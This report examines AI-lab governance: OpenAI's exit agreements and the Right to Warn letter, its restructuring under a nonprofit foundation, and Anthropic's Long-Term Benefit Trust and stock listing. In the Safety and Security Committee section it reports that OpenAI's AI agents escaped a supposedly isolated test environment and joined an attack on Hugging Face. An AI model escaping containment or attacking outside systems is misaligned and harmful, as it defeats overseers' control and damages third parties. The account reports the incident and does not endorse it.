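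Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the exit letter with the 60-day warning, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, including the passages under which people who did not sign a release would lose their vested equity. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

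Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They show that he had every opportunity and a responsibility to know, but not that he read the passages, since chief executives sign many long legal documents that their lawyers prepare. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the exit letter is short, its warning is one plain sentence, and he was OpenAI's general counsel when he signed it. If both men were telling the truth, OpenAI threatened its former staff's savings for years without its chief executive or top lawyer noticing. That is possible, but it would be a poor defence for a company whose board had dismissed Altman six months earlier over his lack of candour.

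### The release of former staff

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees. CNBC, which saw the message, reported that OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork.

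OpenAI made one exception to the release, for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. This is defensible, because a person who negotiated such an agreement may want OpenAI to remain bound by it. But senior staff are the most likely to have had the bargaining power to get one, and their criticism would be the best informed. OpenAI did not say how many of these agreements existed. Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of former staff, and AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed receiving a release.

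The tender offers were a bigger omission. Asked whether it would exclude former employees from them, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This addressed people who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign or had criticised the company, and it was an expectation rather than a promise. Former employees told Vox that OpenAI's retreat from any one means of retaliation did little to reassure them, because the incorporation documents gave it many others.

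OpenAI's retreat was also voluntary. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the law that had allowed the company to propose such agreements did not change, and any other AI developer could still offer its staff the same terms.

### The letter's four principles

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI researcher, organised a group of current and former staff who wanted commitments from the whole industry. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox article and represented the group without charge. On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to accept four principles:

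1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
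4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, even though the company had dropped its non-disparagement clause less than two weeks before. Nanda was the only current employee of any AI developer to sign by name. He has since led a research team at Google DeepMind, which suggests that signing did not ruin his career there, though this is a single case at one company.

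The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements allowed them to complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also doubted that special forms of corporate governance could make up for these gaps. Carroll Wainwright, a signatory, had left OpenAI saying that his faith in its nonprofit structure had "significantly waned".

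OpenAI replied that it agreed on the importance of "rigorous debate" and was proud of its safety record. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to its new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, as The Decoder reported. Google did not comment. OpenAI's hotline met part of the second principle, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation, and for anonymity that staff could verify. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders could hardly judge how seriously the company took its commitments.

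### Secrets and security

The letter's last two principles address the common objection that disclosures can hand technical secrets to competitors. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge this risk, although they favour whistleblower protection. A sincere employee who publishes a model's test results to show that its safeguards are weak may also teach others how to get round them.

The dispute is about the fourth principle, which would let employees publish confidential information in some circumstances. The need to protect such information is no argument against the first principle, because a person who says that OpenAI is moving too fast reveals nothing confidential, and if she does reveal a secret, her confidentiality agreement already covers it. The third principle also has an explicit exception for trade secrets.

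The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to go to the public. Companies can therefore do much to reduce the security risk themselves. If a researcher can take a dangerous test result to a competent regulator without fear of losing her job, she has little reason to take it to a newspaper. An employer that offers no such route is asking her to trust the managers she is worried about.

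But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A researcher whose concern the board has considered and rejected may sincerely believe that the process failed, while the board believes that it worked and she was wrong. If her judgment is enough, the fourth principle comes close to allowing any employee to publish after losing an argument, but if the company decides, the principle protects nobody. An independent organisation with the expertise to examine the evidence in confidence could make that judgment, but the letter proposes such an organisation only as a recipient of concerns. Unless one is also given the power to decide, a company could reasonably accept the first three principles and refuse the fourth.

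### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's non-disclosure agreements. According to AIWI, they alleged that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping staff from warning regulators. Because the complaint was about the contracts themselves, it could succeed even if OpenAI had never misled an investor about safety.

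The relevant regulation is the SEC's Rule 21F-17. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, under which the SEC rewards people who report violations of securities law. The SEC added the rule to stop companies from using contracts to prevent such reports. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that a company can break the rule merely by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never silences anyone.

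Rule 21F-17 has a large advantage over ordinary contract law because the SEC can penalise a company for a contract's wording without the employee having to speak out or put herself at risk. Under contract law, an employee who believes a clause is unenforceable usually has to break it, wait for the company to act and then persuade a judge or arbitrator that she was right. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A fine of that size would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation at the time, which Vox put at some $80 billion, so the publicity and having to rewrite the contracts would probably have mattered more to the company than the money.

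It is debatable whether OpenAI's release broke the rule. One clause in the published version preserved the employee's right to give information to any state or federal agency and to take part in its investigations, and OpenAI could fairly say that this included the SEC. But in the same clause the employee waived any money she might receive if an agency pursued certain claims on her behalf. If that waiver covered SEC rewards, which can run to millions of dollars, it removed an incentive that Congress had created. The secrecy clause also weakened OpenAI's position. It listed the people to whom an employee could show the agreement, and it allowed her to show a regulator only if the law required the disclosure. A careful lawyer might reconcile the two clauses, but a former employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer could easily conclude that she had to keep the agreement from the SEC.

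Even a complete victory would have had a limited effect, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It would not help someone who wanted to tell a journalist, or an agency with no role in protecting investors, that a model was dangerous.

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed every provision that could penalise staff for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked him about any SEC investigation and how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. No outcome of any SEC investigation is publicly known, but the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so this doesn't mean that it found nothing wrong. It may have examined the agreements and closed the matter,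 perhaps because OpenAI had already changed them, or it may never have opened an investigation.

### Anthropic's severance terms, and the position now

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. After public discussion of its standard severance agreements began in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the terms in a post on LessWrong. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them. AIWI, the source for this account, describes the promise not to enforce them as general in one place and as limited to employees who raise safety concerns in another. The narrower version might not cover a former employee who criticised Anthropic's business practices.

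AIWI reports no threat by Anthropic to anyone's vested equity, which is an important difference from OpenAI's terms. A severance agreement normally offers extra money to someone who is leaving, so a person who refuses it loses only that money and keeps what she has already earned. But an Anthropic employee who signed still gave up, for money, her freedom to criticise a company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety, and outsiders had no way of knowing it. Anthropic began to remove the terms just over a week after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs, and acknowledged them in public only after others had raised the subject. The scandal at OpenAI very likely influenced the timing.

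Both companies have since removed non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, also states that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC. In the January 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored developers on whether they have made clear that their agreements cannot block reports about safety. According to AIWI's summary, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for an explicit statement, OpenAI and Google received 7 each, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero. A zero means that the company has published no such protection. It does not show that the company's contracts silence anyone, but staff deciding whether to speak have little other information.

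A company can keep all these promises and still have power over former staff who own its equity. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, argued in August 2026 that control of tender offers gives unlisted AI developers "enormous leverage", and that Congress should expressly treat taking back equity as unlawful retaliation. A former employee in Kokotajlo's position today would probably not have to sign away the right to criticise OpenAI, but until they could sell their shares without the company's help, they would still have to trust it not to hold the criticism against them.

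## How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. Ordinary stock replaced the equity units that departing staff had once feared losing. The restructuring also settled how much power the charity that founded OpenAI would keep over the business. OpenAI had at first planned to leave the charity with almost none, and former employees and others fought that plan.

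### The charity and its capped subsidiary

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a charity that depended on donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give staff equity. The charity managed this subsidiary directly, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of profit.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above that would go to the charity. The charity's ordinary stake was small, at about 2% according to press reports from 2023. The caps mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which its founders thought possible if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the charity to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so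 the charity could have decided not to sell it at all.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed a conventional structure to raise capital, and its lawyers later argued in court that it could not otherwise compete with Google DeepMind.

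Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocacy groups and former OpenAI staff, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the plan would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder, and that the company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' returns. The campaign also said the attorneys general of Delaware and California would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because the nonprofit would no longer have controlled it.

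### What former employees told the court

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, submitted an amicus brief (an argument from people who are not parties to a case) in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lessig represented them, as he had the Right to Warn group. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that giving it up would betray the trust of people who had joined because of it.

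Much of their evidence concerned recruitment. In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI declares that its primary duty is to humanity. The twelve recalled that OpenAI had presented the charter and the nonprofit's control as serious commitments. They said people recruiting for the company commonly cited its structure as a reason to choose it over competitors such as Google, and used the same argument to persuade staff to stay. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, described the charter as a way to attract idealistic staff without restraining the company.

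The signatories knew first-hand what OpenAI had told them, but twelve people who chose to sign cannot show how many recruits cared about the company's structure. Some had since joined Anthropic, a competitor. Even if they were entirely right, they had no contract entitling them to a particular form of governance, so they could support Musk's case but had little prospect of bringing their own. Signing would also have put at risk the equity of anyone still bound by OpenAI's old exit release, but the company had freed most former staff from it a year earlier.

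OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that its mission would not change. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve former employees now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. This was a weak reply, because the former employees had objected that the nonprofit would lose control, and under the December 2024 plan it would have continued to exist without that control.

Other former staff took their case to the attorneys general. They and their co-signatories argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founding documents put its charitable purpose ahead of any wish to build AGI. They quoted Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*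 (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

By then OpenAI had already changed its plan, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and be a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees' brief, so they did not start the process.

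They and their allies may have had more influence on the details. A week after the reversal, Not For Private Gain warned that nonprofit control was not enough, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have no duty to put its mission first. It said OpenAI would have to write that duty into the corporation's certificate of incorporation. The final terms include such a clause for safety and security, though this does not prove that the attorneys general took the idea from the letter.

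### The owners' stakes

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's share was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. Investors' returns no longer have a cap.

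The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would then be worth over $5 trillion.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' priority | The mission | At best, a balance of mission and profit | The mission on safety and security, a balance on other matters |
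| Nonprofit's power | Direct management | That of a minority shareholder | Appointing and removing directors, and approving safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its powers over directors and safety |

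The Foundation's stake has since become more valuable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lawyers valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion. The ownership percentages are less certain because they date from the closing and OpenAI has raised more money since. In May 2026, Daily Journal described the nonprofit as owning about a quarter of the company.

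Whether the Foundation gained or lost by the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Its 26% stake is worth far more than the old 2% if the company grows like an ordinary technology business. But the old right to all profits above the caps would have been worth more if AGI brought the extraordinary profits that OpenAI designed the caps for. Outsiders can't calculate how high profits would have to be for the Foundation to have lost by the exchange, because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant.

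### Who appoints and removes directors

The Foundation's control comes from Class N shares, a special class that only it holds. Fortune (2026) described the nonprofit as having ceded "74% control", but that figure is the share of the company's equity that belongs to others.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the corporation's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call this power "sole" because shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain reports that the corporation's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders do so by a two-thirds vote, but limits them to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

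Investors would have found it very hard to win such a vote with the stakes they held in October 2025. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, the other shareholders would have needed 66.7% of the stock, which was about nine-tenths of the 74% they held. Microsoft could then have blocked the removal by voting against it too, because the remaining shareholders held only 47%. Even if the vote had succeeded, the Foundation would have chosen the replacement, so investors could have removed a cautious director but not installed a more commercial one.

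The corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain actions, including any change to its mission, a sale of its material assets, the issue of more Class N stock, and amendments that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder. The company's managers therefore can't remove the Foundation's power without its agreement. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can decide to give up that power by relinquishing the Class N stock, but the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

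### When the mission comes first

The directors of OpenAI Group may balance profit against other interests on most questions, as in any Delaware public benefit corporation. On "safety and security issues", however, the certificate allows them to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose tests show that a new model can help people break into power stations, and a three-month delay would cost $5 billion in revenue. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost revenue when deciding whether to delay, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the danger.

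This rule is much stronger than Delaware law's default, but two uncertainties limit it. First, OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The phrase clearly covers the release of a dangerous model, but it might not cover lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly including such decisions. Second, a duty to the mission does not always require caution. A director could vote to release the model out of a sincere belief that humanity will benefit more if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and it would be difficult to determine whether that belief or the $5 billion had motivated the vote.

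Critics have also pointed to changes in how OpenAI describes its mission. Its 2023 tax return described building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune counted six changes of wording over nine filings, and found that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. The changes may reflect the company's priorities, but they do not alter the directors' legal duty. The memorandum ties the corporation to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the tax forms cannot amend.

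Delaware's conditions require the corporation to carry out the mission using the principles in the charter, which the twelve former employees had relied on. These principles include a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise is not in the corporation's certificate, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

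### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

The Foundation exercises its power over safety decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get.

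The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The company's managers write those thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce them would be unable to object that they were too lax. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety.

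The committee has explicit power to halt a release, but no explicit power to halt training or internal testing. Its oversight of development and its authority to require "mitigation measures" could well give it that power. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution and in the contract between the Foundation and the corporation, but OpenAI has published neither. An employee who thinks an internal test is dangerous therefore cannot easily find out whether the committee has the authority to stop it.

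Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted its decisions. He did not identify the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, so it is unclear how dangerous they were or how long the delays lasted.

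Its role in the most serious incident of 2026 is unknown. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

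Not For Private Gain regards the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI is following the mission-only rule, and classes the company as "potentially noncompliant". The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because the rule governs what directors may consider, and employees made the known decisions. Directors who never heard about the suspicious activity could not have weighed profit against it. The incident does show that the committee's authority is of little use unless someone tells its members about a problem in time. They serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had given them dedicated staff. They therefore depend for information on the company's managers, or on employees willing to bypass those managers.

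OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation that followed. In August the company also slowed some of its training and announced stronger safeguards, then restarted its largest training run on the 28th. It is not known whether the committee required any of this. Managers can hold back a model themselves, so a cancelled release, such as that of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, does not by itself show that the committee intervened.

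### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business that enriched them. The twelve former employees filed their brief in this case.

The jury's verdict covered two claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that Musk had given money for a particular charitable purpose and the defendants had used it for another. The second, unjust enrichment, was that they had gained at his expense in a way the law should reverse. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also argued the gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust.

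On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between these arguments. He had three years to bring his claims, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) cites a report that the jurors thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims.

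The verdict therefore did not settle whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether anyone profited unjustly. It also did not approve the 2025 recapitalisation. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not find that its conduct was proper. The verdict also does not support Musk's statement that the defendants stole a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it".

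Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when he learned of the plans. Fortune (2026) quoted the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. If he won, he would probably get another chance to argue his claims rather than an order to undo the restructuring.

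The verdict does not prevent the attorneys general from acting, because they were not parties to the case. California's memorandum states that its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

### Does the nonprofit control the company?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, though the attempt failed within days, and Kolter's testimony about delayed releases is now some evidence against Weissman's claim. A stronger reason to doubt the nonprofit's control is that the same people run both organisations.

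At the time of the recapitalisation, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, including Altman. The Foundation can remove the corporation's directors if they neglect the mission, but those seven would be voting on whether to remove themselves or one another. They owe a duty to the mission as directors of the Foundation, but may weigh shareholders' returns in most decisions they make as directors of the corporation. California requires annual training on how to keep the two duties apart, but the corporation's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

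OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who run the company know more about it than outsiders would, and the independent directors of 2023 had complained of being kept uninformed. But directors who approved a strategy are poorly placed to judge whether it has gone wrong. Kolter's right to attend meetings shows that a director can receive the information without a vote on both boards.

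The attorneys general accepted this argument in part. They required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. As of early September, OpenAI had not named one. The two directors it appointed in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Even with a second Foundation-only director, people who sit on both boards would keep a large majority on the Foundation's board.

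The Foundation's wealth further complicates its role, because nearly all of it is a claim on the company it supervises. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million in assets. A delay that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces what the Foundation can spend on curing diseases. OpenAI sees this as aligning its mission with commercial success. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular rewards speed, since it pays nothing unless the share price grows tenfold. The mission-only rule is meant to keep financial considerations out of safety decisions, but directors who believe that the Foundation's grants serve humanity could count the money as part of the mission.

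Fried and Reiter (2026) have the opposite concern, that the nonprofit has too much power. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they warn that guardians whom investors cannot remove may harm both the investors and the mission.

### Enforcement and the planned listing

If the Foundation's directors fail in their duty, the attorneys general can take them to court. California can also enforce the specific promises in its memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the consent of California's attorney general. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Other public benefit corporations face considerably less supervision. In one respect, the supervision may also exceed that before 2025, when the attorneys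 general had broad authority over the charity but no regular meetings or list of commitments to check.

Neither employees nor members of the public are parties to the memorandum, so they have to persuade an attorney general to act. But the conditions make an insider's evidence more useful. A researcher who learns that directors discussed lost revenue before approving a risky release could report a possible breach of a specific rule, where before she might have had only a general worry about safety. She could also argue that the breach violates state law on directors' duties, which would help her claim protection under California's main whistleblower statute, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

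The next test may be a stock market listing. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC but had not decided when to list. In November, Brockman told a conference that he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report citing Reuters.

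California's memorandum has no provision ending the Foundation's powers when OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. New investors may press for changes to both, and the Foundation's board could agree to them, subject to its duty to the mission and scrutiny by the attorneys general.

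Selling new shares would also shrink the Foundation's percentage stake. If it fell to 15%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require the votes of about 78% of the other shareholders' shares, down from 90% in October 2025. The Foundation would still appoint the replacement as long as it kept its Class N stock.

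## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and later created a business under it, Anthropic began as a company and later added a safeguard designed by its founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing changed the balance of power between the trustees, the founders and the other shareholders.

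### The trust as its designers planned it

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public's interests against stockholders' returns. When Anthropic announced the details of the trust in 2023, it argued that this freedom was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Stockholders who wanted the profit could still remove a director who delayed a profitable model for the public's sake. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on people who never deal with the company, from national security risks to improvements in health, and wanted some of its directors to answer to a stockholder who cared about those effects.

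Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, which only the trust may hold. These shares let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the shares have very little financial value.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows. Unlike most trusts, it serves a purpose rather than particular people, and that purpose matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They cannot ignore the stockholders, and a trustee who wanted to end Anthropic's commercial business altogether would have trouble reconciling that with the trust's purpose.

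Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and three charity leaders, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone, but do not need their approval. By autumn 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, with Shah as chair.

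The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, as certain dates passed or the company met fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. They chose their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and their second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Their choices became a majority in April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

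Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The notice gives the trustees time to object but no power to veto the action.

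If the trustees neglect their duties, Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for employees or the public. At OpenAI, by contrast, a worried employee can at least write to an attorney general with authority over the charity.

### The clause that lets stockholders overrule the trustees

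The designers had to make the trust hard to evade but possible to repair, so they provided three ways to make important changes to it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone.

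Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said it was needed because the trust was an experiment whose design was unlikely to be right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the trustees gain power, because the company expected that it would later need fewer corrections and face greater dangers.

Anthropic did not publish the full details, and the exact threshold makes a large difference. If changing the trust took 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% could block a change that the trustees opposed. At 60%, the trustees would need the support of just over 40%. Even without a vote, trustees have a reason to avoid a confrontation when they think the company is making a serious mistake, because they know stockholders could strip them of their powers.

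### Five classes of stock

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the SEC. It divided the company's common stock into five classes, whose holders and votes NDTV Profit described:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only |
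| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders control | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires one |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors |

Classes E, F and T carry no right to dividends or other money and exist only to distribute votes. Class F is a single share, and each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct a majority of the votes on general matters. Investors can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes, however many Class A shares they buy.

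The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the company. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, including some stock options. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. That implies about 13 billion shares outstanding, of which the founders own roughly an eighth.

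The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The founders' control could easily last for decades, because the special vote begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

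What happened to the supermajority clause is less certain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This suggests that some form of the clause survived and that Class E stock gives employees a part in it. But it does not establish how large a majority is required or whether outside investors' votes also count.

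If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in the kind of conflict that OpenAI's staff decided in 2023 by threatening to leave. Employees who trusted the trustees more than the founders could protect the trustees by withholding their votes. But employees also own shares, which might lose value if the trustees prevailed. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that describes employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission. A vote on the trust's future would test that claim, and the choice would be hardest for employees whose savings are mostly in Anthropic stock.

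### A majority that needs the founders' consent

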